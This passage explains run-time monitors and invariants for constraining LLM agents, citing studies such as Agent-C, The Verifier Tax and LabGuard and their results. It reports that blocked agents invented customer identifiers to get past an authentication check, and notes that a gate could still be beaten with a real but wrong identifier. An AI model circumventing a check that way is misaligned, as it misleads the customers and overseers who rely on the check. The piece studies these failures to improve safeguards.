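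"The agent causes no harm" is a very different property. To use the loop rule, someone would have to write a condition *J* that a program can evaluate in each state. People disagree about what counts as harm, and whether an action causes harm may depend on facts that no program records or on events months later. Even with an agreed definition, a monitor would have to predict which actions make harm unavoidable.

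There may be no safe fallback either. Declining a payment always keeps the total within the cap, but in other tasks doing nothing can cause harm. For example, if an agent stops after cancelling a patient's old prescription but before ordering the new one, the patient could be left without medication.

In practice, people replace "no harm" with narrower rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to write, check and enforce such rules. It finds that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce them, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods.

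The payment gate checks one step at a time, and its guarantee still holds over unlimited operation. Most agent monitors can't offer such a guarantee because they lack a proof that the permitted steps preserve a condition strong enough to imply safety. For some rules, this proof is easy to supply. "Authenticate the customer before opening the account" concerns the order of actions, but it becomes an invariant if one stored bit records whether authentication has happened. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which enforces rules of this kind while the model is writing its action. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent in the domains tested. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 percent, because the system steers the model to a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one.

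Blocking unsafe actions can work badly on its own. *The Verifier Tax* (Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on customer-service tasks with a checker that reviewed each action. The checker stopped up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication step. This single study covered two fairly small open-weight models, so the figures may not apply to stronger agents.

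*The Verifier Tax* notes that its rules apply separately to each turn and keep no record of safety across the task. It proposes a gate that rejects any identifier the agent has not retrieved with an earlier tool call. This would give another simple invariant: every identifier used so far is on the list of those retrieved. The gate would stop invented identifiers, but the agent could still retrieve a real one that belongs to the wrong customer.

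Someone also has to translate each rule into a form a program can test. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language with correct syntax 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. Newer models may do much better. A monitor can't detect such mistakes, because it would preserve the wrong condition.

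*LabGuard* (2026) translates written laboratory rules into monitors for simulated robots. The monitors intervened in at most 0.5 percent of cases and did not reduce the robots' success at their tasks. This shows that the monitors rarely interfere with the robots' work, but it is weaker evidence that they catch what the rules were meant to prevent, because in the main trials the safety layer itself counted the violations. Only a separate test on pouring checked the outcome independently.
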